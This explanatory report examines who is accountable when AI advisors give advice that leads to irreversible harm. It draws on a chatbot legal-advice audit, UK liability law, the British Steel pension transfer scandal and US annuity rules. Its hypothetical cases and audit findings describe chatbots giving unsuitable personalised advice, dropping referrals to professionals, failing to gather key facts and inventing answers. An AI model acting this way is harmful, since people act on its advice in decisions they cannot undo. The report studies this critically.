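# Accountability of AI advisors for advice that leads to irreversible harm

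## Advice, irreversible decisions and the rules that govern them

An AI advisor is a chatbot or software agent that recommends a course of action to a particular person, whatever its maker calls it. People now ask these systems questions they would once have taken to a financial advisor, a doctor or a lawyer, and some of the resulting decisions are irreversible. For human advisors in these fields, legislators, regulators and courts have developed rules over many decades that determine what an advisor must find out before making a recommendation, how long a client has to reconsider, and who pays when the advice was bad. How far these rules apply to AI advisors, and which of them are worth extending, remains unsettled.

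Three hypothetical cases show how AI advice can lead to irreversible decisions. In the first, a 57-year-old bus driver asks a chatbot whether to give up a guaranteed workplace pension for a cash sum that he can invest himself. The chatbot recommends the transfer and he signs. He cannot undo it, because the scheme does not take former members back.

On a Friday night, a woman notices flashes and then a shadow at the edge of one eye. She asks an AI advisor whether it can wait. It replies that tired eyes often do this, so she rests over the weekend while her retina detaches. The surgeon who operates on Monday cannot restore her central vision.

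A man who has lost an immigration case asks a chatbot whether he can delay filing his appeal until a document arrives from abroad. He follows its advice to wait, and the deadline passes a week before the document arrives.

### Information and advice

The driver received advice, meaning a recommendation fitted to his own circumstances, whereas a web page on the general risks of pension transfers would have given him information. Most professional rules apply only to advice. In American law, anyone may explain what a statute provides, but applying it to one person's situation without a law license is unauthorized practice. American securities rules draw a similar line around "impersonal" investment advice, which does not claim to meet any particular person's needs, and Britain's financial regulator faces the same problem of distinguishing information from advice with general-purpose chatbots.

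A book gives information rather than advice because it cannot take in the reader's facts. A chatbot can, and newer ones do so readily. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to a worker who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and wanted to know whether they had lost their job. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, began by disclaiming any legal qualification and offered general information. GPT-5.5 Pro, from 2026, assumed that the worker was in California and predicted how the employer would treat the outburst.

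To measure the drift, the same researchers took 65 court decisions on unauthorized practice, in fields such as immigration and foreclosure where mistakes can be permanent. They turned each decision into three requests of the kind the judges had ruled on and gave them to 23 chatbots released since 2023. Of 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice. Rates for individual models ranged from 20.3% to 88.5%, and newer models gave advice more often. The researchers designed the requests to elicit legal advice, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how often chatbots give it in ordinary conversation. A language model classified the responses, and it agreed with the human annotators less closely than they agreed with each other.

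Escher and colleagues found that 81% of chatbot responses suggested seeing a lawyer. Newer models did this less often, though that trend is statistically weak (p = 0.077). There is much stronger evidence that referrals decline within a conversation. Between the first and second exchange, the referral rate fell in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, so chatbots tend to suggest a lawyer less often just as the conversation turns to the user's own case.

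The maker's policy seems to matter a lot too. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped listing legal advice as a hazard in the document that guides its Claude models. Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice at a rate 35.6 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the change. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy may not explain the whole gap.

### How a decision becomes irreversible

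An irreversible decision here means one that nobody can undo, or can undo only by accepting a loss close to the original one. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) writes that a loss is irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, when what can be done is not enough, or perhaps when outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

The woman's lost sight is physically irreversible, and no court or payment can restore it. The missed appeal is legally irreversible because a rule forbids a judge from hearing the case, although the judge would otherwise be able to. Such rules sometimes have exceptions, but these are usually narrow and granted at someone else's discretion. The pension transfer is irreversible only financially. The scheme will not readmit the driver, but an actuary can calculate what he gave up, and a payment of that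 amount would put him roughly where he would have been.

These differences determine how much a remedy can achieve after the harm is done. Redress, meaning money or another remedy for a person harmed by bad advice, can come close to curing a financial loss if somebody solvent owes it, but for the harm to the eye it is only consolation. The boundaries are not sharp. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, from its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a cleared primary forest, which may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much like it but works differently. Similarly, a court that makes good a pension shortfall after nine years repairs only part of the harm, because the driver has already worked through the retirement he had planned.

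### Rules before the advice, before the act and after the harm

The earliest control is the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a regulator's permission from those that do not. The most demanding standard inside it is fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and put the client's interests before one's own. This duty applies before any advice is given, because it governs how the advisor arrives at a recommendation.

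The *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the fiduciary duty that American investment advisers owe their clients. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, judged by the client's own objectives. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate every conflict of interest that might slant the advice, "consciously or unconsciously", or to disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC left the duty as a principle instead of writing detailed rules so that it could fit many kinds of service. Under one of the two antifraud provisions behind the duty, the SEC has to prove only carelessness, not intent. The word "unconsciously" is useful for software, since a system tuned to please its users or sell a product may give slanted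 advice without anyone intending it. Some scholars would make AI companies fiduciaries outright.

A suitability rule also applies before the advice is given but requires less. The advisor must learn the client's circumstances, aims and ability to bear loss, and recommend only what fits them. If two annuities both fit a client but one pays the advisor three times the commission, a suitability rule alone lets the advisor recommend that one, whereas a duty of loyalty forbids it unless the client knows of the commission and accepts it.

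Suitability rules depend on the advisor asking questions, which chatbots do badly. Four practising attorneys who reviewed a sample of the transcripts for Escher and colleagues repeatedly complained that the chatbots had not drawn out essential facts. In immigration cases, this led to muddled lists of options, some with missteps that would make a migrant more visible to the officials seeking to deport them. Licensed firms that use AI can have a related problem. Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain warn in *Investment Advisers' Fiduciary Duties* that a system that infers a client's risk appetite from tracked behaviour may contradict what the client has expressly asked for.

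Disclosure means telling the client a fact relevant to the advice, such as how the advisor earns money from it. The advisor does this before or while giving the advice, and leaves the client to judge how much the fact matters.

Informed consent should come after the advice and before the act. A doctor explains what a treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and goes ahead only if the patient agrees. This works because the doctor who explains the treatment can also withhold it. Nobody has that control when a chatbot suggests staying at home, and the woman with the shadow in her eye stayed away from hospital without consenting to anything.

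Two other rules give clients time to reconsider advice before a decision becomes final. A waiting period is a required delay between agreeing to an act and carrying it out. A cooling-off right lets a client cancel without penalty for a set time after agreeing. A waiting period delays the act even if the client does nothing, whereas a client who does nothing during a cooling-off period remains bound by the contract. Cancelling also cannot undo a physically irreversible act that has already taken place, so lawmakers attach cooling-off rights to sales and waiting periods to surgery.

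Negligence and strict liability apply only after harm has occurred, though the prospect of paying damages may make an advisor more careful beforehand. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused foreseeable harm. Pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property, is harder to recover. English courts generally allow a claim for such loss from bad advice only if the advisor assumed responsibility for the advice and the claimant reasonably relied on it. They took that position in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a case about a bank's credit reference, but the claimant lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". The driver's loss is purely economic, but the woman's is not.

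Strict liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. A claimant would not have to show what a developer should have done differently, but in Britain strict liability applies to AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product.

### The value of waiting

Economists have a precise account of why it can be worth paying to delay a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher (1997) restated it in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a tract now, or leave it and decide next period, by which time the owner will know whether the land is worth more developed or preserved. Development is permanent.

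An owner who ignores the chance to learn compares the two averages and takes the larger. One who waits will see which use is better and then choose it, and so can expect the average of the larger values. In symbols, with B for the second-period benefit of each choice and E for its expected value, waiting adds

E[max(B developed, B preserved)] − max(E[B developed], E[B preserved]).

This quantity is never negative, and the result does not depend on the owner being averse to risk.

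For example, suppose a pension transfer gains £50,000 with probability 0.8 and loses £150,000 with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a delay costs £1,000 and reveals half of the mistaken transfers in time for the client to cancel them.

| | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are permanent | 0.8 × 50,000 − 0.2 × 150,000 = £10,000 | 0.8 × 50,000 − 0.1 × 150,000 − 1,000 = £24,000 |
| Any mistake can be reversed for £5,000 | 0.8 × 50,000 − 0.2 × 5,000 = £39,000 | 0.8 × 50,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 − 1,000 = £38,500 |

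The delay costs £1,000 and saves a tenth of the cost of a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than £10,000. It is worth £14,000 when mistakes are permanent and loses £500 when they are cheap to reverse. Ordinary purchases seldom meet that threshold, so a compulsory wait before every piece of advice would mostly waste people's time.

This calculation leaves out clients whom the delay might deter from transfers that would have gone well. Each of them would forgo £50,000, and waiting would have no net benefit once 35% of all the good transfers were abandoned.

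It also assumes that the client learns something during the delay. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because information arrives in the meantime, and that the information has value only if the decision is still open. A client who consults an independent adviser during the delay may well discover the mistake, but one who asks the same chatbot the same question again probably will not. Earlier research cited by Escher and colleagues found that lay people often check a chatbot's legal information with another chatbot, or not at all.

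Sometimes delay causes the irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy. Postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue. Delay was also the danger in the cases of the detached retina and the missed appeal. A rule requiring a wait would have protected the bus driver, but would only have used up the hours or days the other two people needed.

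### What changes when the advisor is an AI system

A licensed financial adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance, which covers losses from negligent advice. An AI advisor usually has neither a licence nor its own insurance. Yet the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026). In medicine, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) notes that malpractice law determines who is liable for a clinician's harmful advice, but no equivalent covers chatbots. The paper recommends extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance.

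The protections missing from AI advice have to be weighed against the fact that many people cannot afford a lawyer. Some scholars would relax the rules on unauthorized practice of law for that reason. They can point out that lawyers file more of the complaints about unauthorized practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries in a given year. But there is little evidence that chatbots leave people without lawyers better off, and Escher and colleagues cite a finding that litigants who draft court papers with AI fare worse.

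An AI advisor's mistake can also reach far more people than a human advisor's. A human advisor who misreads a pension rule misleads the clients of one practice. A model that makes the same error can repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question, in every firm that has built a service on that model, until its maker notices. One correction can then spread just as widely, which no retraining of human advisors could match. But it comes too late for anyone who has already signed an irreversible agreement, and insurers find a thousand claims with one cause much harder to cover than a thousand unrelated ones.

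The conversation also leaves a record. Disputes over human advice often depend on what two people remember of a meeting, whereas a chatbot's user may be able to produce every word. That helps a claimant, but lawyer-client privilege does not protect what the user typed, and the attorneys in the audit saw chatbots ask for sensitive details that the advice did not require. Companies also retire some models within months, so an expert witness may have a complete transcript but no way to test how the model would have answered a slightly different question.

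### Who answers for the advice

The fullest recent account of how English law divides responsibility among the companies and people behind an AI advisor is a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology disputes. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The statement lists data providers, developers of foundation models (the general-purpose systems on which others build), developers of particular applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. It is an opinion that binds no court, and very few cases on AI liability have yet come to judgment.

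The taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Under vicarious liability, a firm must compensate a client for an employee's careless advice even if the firm itself was not at fault. If the firm's chatbot gives the same advice, the client needs another basis for a claim, such as a contract or proof that somebody was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system.

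One such route is fairly easy, because the taskforce thinks a firm that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for the chatbot's negligent misstatements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers already making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented. A firm or public body with a duty that it may not delegate, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients, also cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Caiazza and colleagues similarly consider American investment advisers responsible for every decision their AI programs make.

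Professionals who use AI in their own work are responsible for the result. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) states the rule that an American lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its content, whatever tool produced the draft. The taskforce expects English courts to hold careless users liable for foreseeable harm in general, and adds that a professional may one day be negligent for failing to use AI that competent colleagues rely on.

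The developer's liability is the least certain. The taskforce considers the developer of a narrow application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of a foundation model unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It takes a stricter view of systems that act by themselves. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that liability of the developer, the deploying firm or both is "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

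Courts elsewhere have begun to look directly at the companies that make AI systems. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating falsehoods that its AI-written search summaries had contained about certain publishers. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, the court reasoned that the summaries were new statements rather than pointers to other people's. In the United States, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

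The bus driver would struggle to recover his loss under English law. The taskforce regards the careless user as the natural defendant, but here the user is the victim. There is also no intermediary firm between him and the model's maker. Because his loss is purely economic, he would have to show that the maker assumed responsibility for the advice, probably despite terms of use that deny it. Strict liability does not help, because software on its own is unlikely to count as goods under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the point.

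His best argument is foreseeability. More than a quarter of consumers trust AI for financial advice, so a maker can hardly call a question about a pension an unforeseeable use. He would still have to prove that he would have kept the pension without the chatbot's answer, or at least that the answer contributed materially to his loss. If he had asked the same model the same question through his bank's app, under the bank's name, he could have sued the bank for the answer.

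## Unsuitable advice to leave the British Steel pension scheme

A real case like the bus driver's happened on a large scale with licensed human advisers. In 2017 and 2018, 7,834 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme gave up guaranteed pensions for cash sums totalling £2.8 billion. About 95% of them had taken regulated advice, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022). Roughly half of the advice was unsuitable, even though these members, unlike the bus driver, had a suitability rule, a regulator, an ombudsman and a compensation fund to protect them.

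### What the members gave up

A defined benefit pension pays an income for life based on salary and years of service. If its investments do badly, the employer has to make up the shortfall. In a defined contribution pension, the member has a pot of money and bears the investment risk. Members of a defined benefit scheme who have not yet drawn their pension can often swap it for a lump sum, called a transfer value, which goes into a defined contribution pension.

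Actuaries calculate the transfer value by estimating the future pension payments and discounting them to their present value. At a discount rate r, a payment of P due in t years is worth P/(1 + r)^t now, so £10,000 due in 20 years is worth £3,769 at 5% and £5,537 at 3%. In April 2017 the British Steel trustees moved to a less risky investment strategy, which lowered the discount rate and sharply raised transfer values. The average was £365,000 and some exceeded £1 million, although the pensions they replaced had not grown.

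Once a scheme has paid the transfer value, it owes the member nothing more. The buyer of a new personal pension usually has a cooling-off right, but this cancels only the contract with the new provider. The old scheme is not a party to that contract and need not take the money back. A steelworker who changed his mind within the cancellation period could cancel the new pension, but he had no right to return to the old one and would have to find somewhere else to put the money.

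### The deadline and the advisers' fees

Tata Steel UK, the employer behind the scheme, had reported losses of £2 billion over five years. In August 2017 the Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace schemes, approved terms for separating the company from its pension liabilities. Members had until 22 December to choose between a new scheme with smaller future increases and the old one, which was about to enter the Pension Protection Fund. The fund takes over pension schemes when employers become insolvent and typically pays somewhat less than the original pension.

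About 44,000 members who had not started drawing their pensions could also transfer out altogether if they sent in their documents by 16 February 2018. The old scheme was due to enter assessment for the Pension Protection Fund on 29 March, and a Pensions Ombudsman determination notes that trustees may no longer allow transfers to another scheme once assessment begins. The trustees also strictly enforced the deadline for choosing the new scheme. In the Pensions Ombudsman's *British Steel Pension Scheme (PO-39731)*, a man selected the new scheme but forgot to sign the form, so he ended up in the Pension Protection Fund, and the ombudsman did not uphold his complaint.

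Anyone with a pension worth more than £30,000 had to consult a regulated adviser before transferring. Parliament introduced this safeguard in 2015, when it gave people aged 55 and over freer access to their pension savings. As a result, thousands of people in the steel towns with little financial experience went to small local firms, many of which had rarely handled more than a few transfers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) identified about 369 firms that gave advice, 235 of them on fewer than ten transfers each. Some members met their adviser through third parties who approached them outside work and offered a free meal.

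Most of the advisers used contingent charging, and so earned a fee only if the client transferred. If the fee was 2% of the average transfer value, an adviser would receive £7,300 for recommending a transfer and nothing for telling the client to stay, though the work was much the same. The FCA estimates that 79% of the members who took advice left the scheme. That figure alone does not prove that the fees biased the advice, because many of these members distrusted Tata and wanted to leave before they met an adviser.

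### The suitability test and the reviewed files

The FCA's test was stricter than an ordinary suitability rule. Because a defined benefit pension guarantees an income, the FCA's guidance was that advisers should start by assuming a transfer would be unsuitable, and recommend one only if they could clearly show that it was in the client's best interests. To show this, advisers had to know what income the client would need in retirement and how much loss the client could bear, and had to consider where the money would be invested. In June 2017, during the restructuring, the FCA consulted on dropping this assumption, but it abandoned the idea in March 2018.

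A National Audit Office case study describes "John", who had worked at the steelworks for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. His adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away, asked nothing about his finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his pension had fallen in value by £80,000.

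The FCA later reviewed 192 British Steel files from 28 firms. It rated 47% of the recommendations unsuitable and 21% suitable, while 32% contained too little information to judge. In a sample of 377 files from the whole transfer market, only 17% were unsuitable. Some firms objected to the FCA's sampling. However, the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) reports that when firms later had to review their own British Steel advice and ask clients for missing facts, they rated 49.4% of it unsuitable. Firms had good reason to rate their own advice leniently, so an estimate of about half is probably not too high.

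Typical losses are hard to establish because nobody recorded the total. The best early figure comes from 670 claims against failed firms, where losses averaged £82,600 and ranged from nothing to £489,000. These people had chosen to claim, so they may have lost more than other members.

### How firms calculated redress

At first the FCA relied on complaints. A member had to complain to the adviser, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the adviser's response was unsatisfactory. If the firm was insolvent, the claim went to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which pays compensation from a levy on the industry. By early 2022 only a quarter of the members who had left after taking advice had complained, even though the ombudsman was upholding 98% of British Steel complaints about unsuitable advice.

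Many members did not know they had grounds for a complaint. In a 2017 survey, 263 of 288 respondents believed their adviser had acted in their best interests. Some were reluctant to accuse a local adviser they knew, and others blamed themselves. A remedy that depends on complaints works badly when clients cannot tell that the advice was bad, and the same problem would arise with advice from a fluent chatbot.

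Starting in 2020, the FCA also arranged for 45 high-risk firms to review their advice to about 2,500 members. Seventeen of these firms could not afford the review and entered insolvency proceedings. The FCA had already considered a compulsory redress scheme for the whole transfer market in January 2020, but its staff advised against it, partly because the cost of the reviews would bankrupt so many firms.

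A compulsory scheme for British Steel cases alone finally began on 28 February 2023. It covered advice given between 26 May 2016 and 29 March 2018 and worked as follows:

1. By 28 March 2023, each firm identified the clients whose cases fell within the scheme and wrote to them.
2. By 28 September, it judged whether its advice had been suitable. If it thought so, it gave the client's details to the FCA, which told the client how to get an independent review from the ombudsman.
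3. If the advice was unsuitable, the firm calculated the loss with the FCA's own calculator.
4. It offered any cash payment by 28 December, or a payment into the client's pension by 28 February 2024.

The calculation assumed that the client would use the pot to buy an annuity, a contract that pays a guaranteed income for life. In symbols, with A for the cost of an annuity matching the lost pension and V for the current value of the pot,

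redress = max(0, A − V).

Suppose a man gave up a pension of £15,000 a year and now has a pot of £390,000. If each pound of yearly income costs £30, he needs £450,000 to replace the pension and receives the £60,000 shortfall as compensation. If the price falls to £25, he needs only £375,000 and receives nothing, although the advice was just as bad.

Annuity prices did fall, and firms found no loss in 70% of the unsuitable cases under the scheme. Only 360 people received offers, worth £8.7 million in total. The FCA had expected about £50 million, Nazir reports in *FCA's British Steel pensions redress scheme pays out just £8.7m*. The average offer was about £24,000, compared with roughly £64,000 for people whose cases were settled before the scheme. In Pensions Expert's *British Steel redress hit by falling annuity prices*, Brian Nimmo, head of redress at the consultancy Broadstone, criticised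 how much the outcome depended on the date of assessment.

The FCA argues that redress should compensate for a loss, not punish the firm, and that a court would probably calculate damages in a similar way. This is a fair answer to the complaint about timing, because a client needs less money to replace his pension if annuities have become cheaper. It is less convincing for a client who is too young to buy an annuity. The man with £390,000 has enough on the day of the calculation, but if the price returns to £30 before he retires, he will be £60,000 short unless investment growth covers the gap.

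The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who independently reviews complaints against Britain's financial regulators, concluded that the FCA should not have described the redress scheme's aim as returning members, as far as possible, to their former position, because cash towards a future annuity cannot replace a guaranteed income. Some members may end up better off, but they now carry a risk that their employer used to bear. Paying the calculated amount may therefore not fully reverse even a purely financial loss.

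Former members had proposed using a bulk or deferred annuity to restore their guaranteed pension income. The FCA replied that no provider had made a sufficiently detailed proposal, and that it could not force people to move their pension pots into a particular product. The Complaints Commissioner found no sufficiently developed alternative that the FCA had unreasonably rejected, so recommended no further compensation.

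### When the adviser had failed

Advisers had to hold enough resources to compensate clients for bad advice, usually through professional indemnity insurance. This insurance covers complaints made during the policy year, not advice given during that year. After the British Steel transfers, premiums rose from 1–1.5% of a firm's turnover to 3–6%. Some insurers refused to cover pension transfers, and others excluded British Steel transfers. A firm that had been insured when it gave the advice could therefore be uninsured when the client complained.

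Many firms failed, and their clients turned to the FSCS, which capped its payments at £50,000 for firms that failed before April 2019 and £85,000 for later failures. Someone who had lost £489,000 could recover at most about a sixth of it. By early 2022 the FSCS had put the losses in the claims it upheld at £55.3 million and awarded £37.3 million, so members went without £18 million that their advisers had owed them. John, whose adviser was insolvent, was fairly lucky to receive £74,000.

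By 2024, at least 1,870 people had received offers worth about £106 million in total. Another 1,744 had received unsuitable advice but were offered nothing because the calculation showed no loss. The Complaints Commissioner estimated that about 350 more may never have claimed. About 70% of the money came from the FSCS, so firms that had not given the advice paid for most of the redress through its levy.

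The delay made this worse. Emergency rules to stop firms from moving their assets out of reach came only in April 2022, four years after the transfers. The Complaints Commissioner thought more firms might still have had valid insurance if the compulsory scheme had started earlier.

### The ban on contingent charging

In February 2018, a parliamentary committee called contingent charging a key driver of poor advice. The FCA banned the practice from 1 October 2020, with limited exceptions, and most advisers must now charge the same whether or not they recommend a transfer. The FCA had struggled to find definitive evidence of its effect and feared that a ban would leave fewer people able to get advice. The FCA's former chief executive told MPs in 2022 that the alternatives had looked "just as bad".

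The National Audit Office's figures for the whole British market include the first full year of the ban, which is the last row below.

| Year to September | People advised | Advised to transfer | Share advised to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 102,392 | 70,761 | 69% |
| 2019 | 56,113 | 32,213 | 57% |
| 2020 | 53,475 | 31,132 | 58% |
| 2021 | 32,134 | 20,155 | 63% |

The number of people receiving advice fell by 40% in that year, but advisers told a larger share of them to transfer. People who expected to be told to stay may have stopped seeking advice because they would now have to pay for it, though the figures don't show whether this happened. If it did, the remaining clients had better reasons to transfer, and the higher share is not evidence about the quality of the advice.

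The figures also don't show how the ban affected the supply of advice. The number of firms authorised to give transfer advice fell from 2,987 in January 2017 to 1,160 in January 2022, but the decline began before the ban, and insurance costs were driving firms out at the same time. The figures do rule out the simple account that advisers stopped recommending transfers once they had no financial reason to do so.

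### Bad rules or late enforcement

Legislators could regulate AI advisors by extending the suitability rule to them, so it matters whether the steelworkers were harmed because the rule was inadequate or because the FCA enforced a good rule too late.

The suitability standard worked well. The ombudsman, the FSCS and the firms could all apply it to old files, and the firms found that half of their own advice failed it. John's adviser ignored the existing definition of suitability, so a better one would not have helped him.

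The rules around the standard were much weaker. Advisers had to presume that a transfer was unsuitable, yet most were paid only if they recommended one. The Complaints Commissioner also criticised the rules on qualifications, insurance and capital. A small firm could advise on hundreds of transfers regardless of its reserves, even though a single bad transfer could create a liability larger than its capital.

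Even so, contingent charging cannot fully explain why so much of the British Steel advice was unsuitable. It was common throughout the transfer market, where the FCA found 17% of advice unsuitable, against 47% for British Steel. The deadline, the sudden demand and the members' distrust of Tata probably account for much of the difference. But even without a deadline, a smaller FCA review of transfer advice from 2015 and 2016 also found 17% unsuitable, compared with about 4% in other kinds of financial advice.

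The argument that the FCA acted too late rests on what it knew. In 2014 it found that a third of the advice on transfers that employers had encouraged with incentives was unsuitable. In an internal assessment in April 2015, it predicted a "strong likelihood of consumer detriment" from transfers after the pension reforms. Yet it had regular contact with only five of the 369 firms and did not collect data on how many defined benefit transfers they were arranging. In September 2017 it heard that advisers were touting for business in Port Talbot, home of the largest steelworks, but judged the reports too vague to act on.

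The FCA maintains that the circumstances were unique and that it had no "actionable intelligence" until a conference on 7 and 8 November 2017. The earlier evidence was indeed weak grounds for restricting a whole market, because the FCA's first review after the reforms covered only 29 files and rated 6% of them unsuitable and 59% unclear. But so many unclear files were also a reason to investigate further, and the FCA needed no proof of wrongdoing to ask firms whether they were advising steelworkers. Pensions Expert reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, found the FCA "consistently behind the curve". The Complaints Commissioner agreed, but the Commissioner's guidance for complainants says that the FCA rejected her finding, which does not bind it.

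She criticised the FCA's supervision before and during the transfers more than its punishment of wrongdoing afterwards, and found no undue delay in its action against the firms it pursued. By 2024 the FCA had banned 15 people from some or all financial work and required £8.87 million in fines and payments to the FSCS. Some of those cases were under appeal, and none of these measures could return a member to the scheme.

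There was still time to intervene in January 2018, when only 2,054 transfers, about a quarter of the eventual total, had gone through. In December 2017, the trustees had written to about 12,000 members who had asked for a transfer quotation, telling them that transferring would not be the best course for most people. The letter warned of investment scams but not of unsuitable advice from authorised firms. Some members may have heeded it, but thousands still transferred. An independent check of each recommendation before the scheme released the money could have stopped many of the later transfers, as long as it did not make members miss the February deadline.

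The record therefore supports keeping the suitability standard but changing the conditions in which advisers apply it. Some of those changes would be easier to make for an AI advisor. The FCA learned how 369 firms were advising steelworkers only by reviewing client files, mostly after the clients had acted. A regulator with the necessary powers could test a chatbot on hundreds of invented pension cases before its release and mark the answers against the same presumption. Compensating clients would be no easier, since the advisers' capital and insurance could not cover the claims from even one pension scheme.

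## Duties of loyalty for people who sell annuities in the United States

Most British Steel advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred. Americans who sell annuities usually work on similar terms, earning a commission from the insurer on each sale. Britain eventually banned fees that depend on the transfer going ahead for most pension transfers, but American regulators have largely left commissions in place and argued over how loyal the seller must be to the buyer. That duty depends on the seller's registration and, for brokers, on the state. Economists have used these differences to measure the duty's effects.

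### What it costs to reverse a purchase

A variable annuity is a contract with an insurance company. The buyer pays a premium, chooses among the investment funds offered inside the contract, and can later take the proceeds as a lump sum or an income for life. The buyer pays the funds' fees and also pays the insurer for insurance features, such as a promise that the buyer's heirs will get back at least the premium.

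People often buy annuities with money from a retirement rollover. An American who leaves a job can move savings from a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement plan, into an individual retirement account and buy an annuity there. Both accounts already postpone tax on investment gains, so an annuity's tax deferral adds nothing. The buyer needs another reason to pay for the annuity, such as a guaranteed income.

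An insurer that has paid a commission recovers it gradually from the contract's annual charges. If the buyer ends the contract early, the insurer recovers the rest through a surrender charge, which usually starts at several percent and falls to zero over six to eight years. Many contracts allow small withdrawals each year without this charge.

Suppose a retired nurse rolls over $200,000 into an annuity with a 7% surrender charge that falls by one percentage point a year. The annuity costs 1.5 percentage points a year more than the funds in her old plan, and she has no use for the insurance. If we ignore investment growth, leaving after k years costs her (7 − k) + 1.5k percent of the premium.

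| Years held | Surrender charge | Extra annual costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14,000 | $0 | $14,000 |
| 1 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $17,000 |
| 7 | $0 | $21,000 | $21,000 |

Even if the nurse notices the mistake almost at once, she pays $14,000 to leave the annuity and avoid losing $21,000. If the annuity cost only one percentage point a year more than her old funds, she would lose $14,000 whenever she left. Her former employer's plan may also refuse to take the money back. The purchase is nearly irreversible, although the nurse, unlike the steelworkers, can read the price of leaving in the contract before she signs.

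### Three standards applied to one sale

Suppose the insurer pays the nurse's broker 6%, or $12,000, for selling this annuity. The broker would earn $4,000 for selling a cheaper annuity with similar guarantees, and nothing if the nurse left her savings in the plan.

Until 2020, the main standard for this sale was Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator. It required the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that the annuity suited the customer, given her age, finances, tax position, need for cash and tolerance for risk. If she needed the money for a new roof next year, an annuity with a seven-year surrender schedule would be unsuitable. Otherwise, both annuities might be suitable. FINRA's guidance said that a broker must not pick a product for its larger commission, but motives are hard to prove, and the text of the rule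 did not require the broker to compare costs.

A separate FINRA rule on variable annuities requires a supervisor at the brokerage to approve the sale before the application goes to the insurer. This check is not independent, because the supervisor works for the firm that collects the commission.

Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to ordinary customers in June 2020. The broker must now act in the nurse's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting the broker's own interest first. The broker must weigh costs and the reasonably available alternatives, including leaving her savings where they are. The broker may still recommend the annuity with the $12,000 commission, but needs another reason for doing so. The firm must disclose the conflict and reduce the conflict's influence on the broker, and it may not run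 short-term contests or bonuses for selling particular securities. The duty ends with the recommendation unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes the fiduciary duty described earlier, so an adviser would need the nurse's informed consent to any conflict of interest that remained. The duty lasts as long as the relationship. Most annuity sellers do not owe this duty because the Act exempts brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their sales and who receive no special payment for it.

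The fiduciary duty also leaves some incentives in place. An adviser who charges 1% of assets a year has no reason to prefer the annuity with the larger commission, but would earn $2,000 a year if the nurse rolled over her savings and nothing if she left them in her old plan. Facciolo (2015) argues that the American debate "has taken a wrong turn" by asking who should be a fiduciary instead of examining particular practices and the conflicts they create. The example partly supports his argument, because all three standards could permit the sale, and the ban on sales contests is more definite than anything in the general duty of loyalty.

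### Evidence that the duty improves advice

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors, posing as customers, to financial advisers. The auditors made more than 250 visits in and around Boston, according to a summary by Schoar (2015), and asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their workplace plans. Some said they wanted to chase funds with high recent returns, a mistake that earns advisers fees. Others presented portfolios with too much of their employer's stock or a diversified mix of cheap index funds, and the adviser stood to gain by moving the money in both cases.

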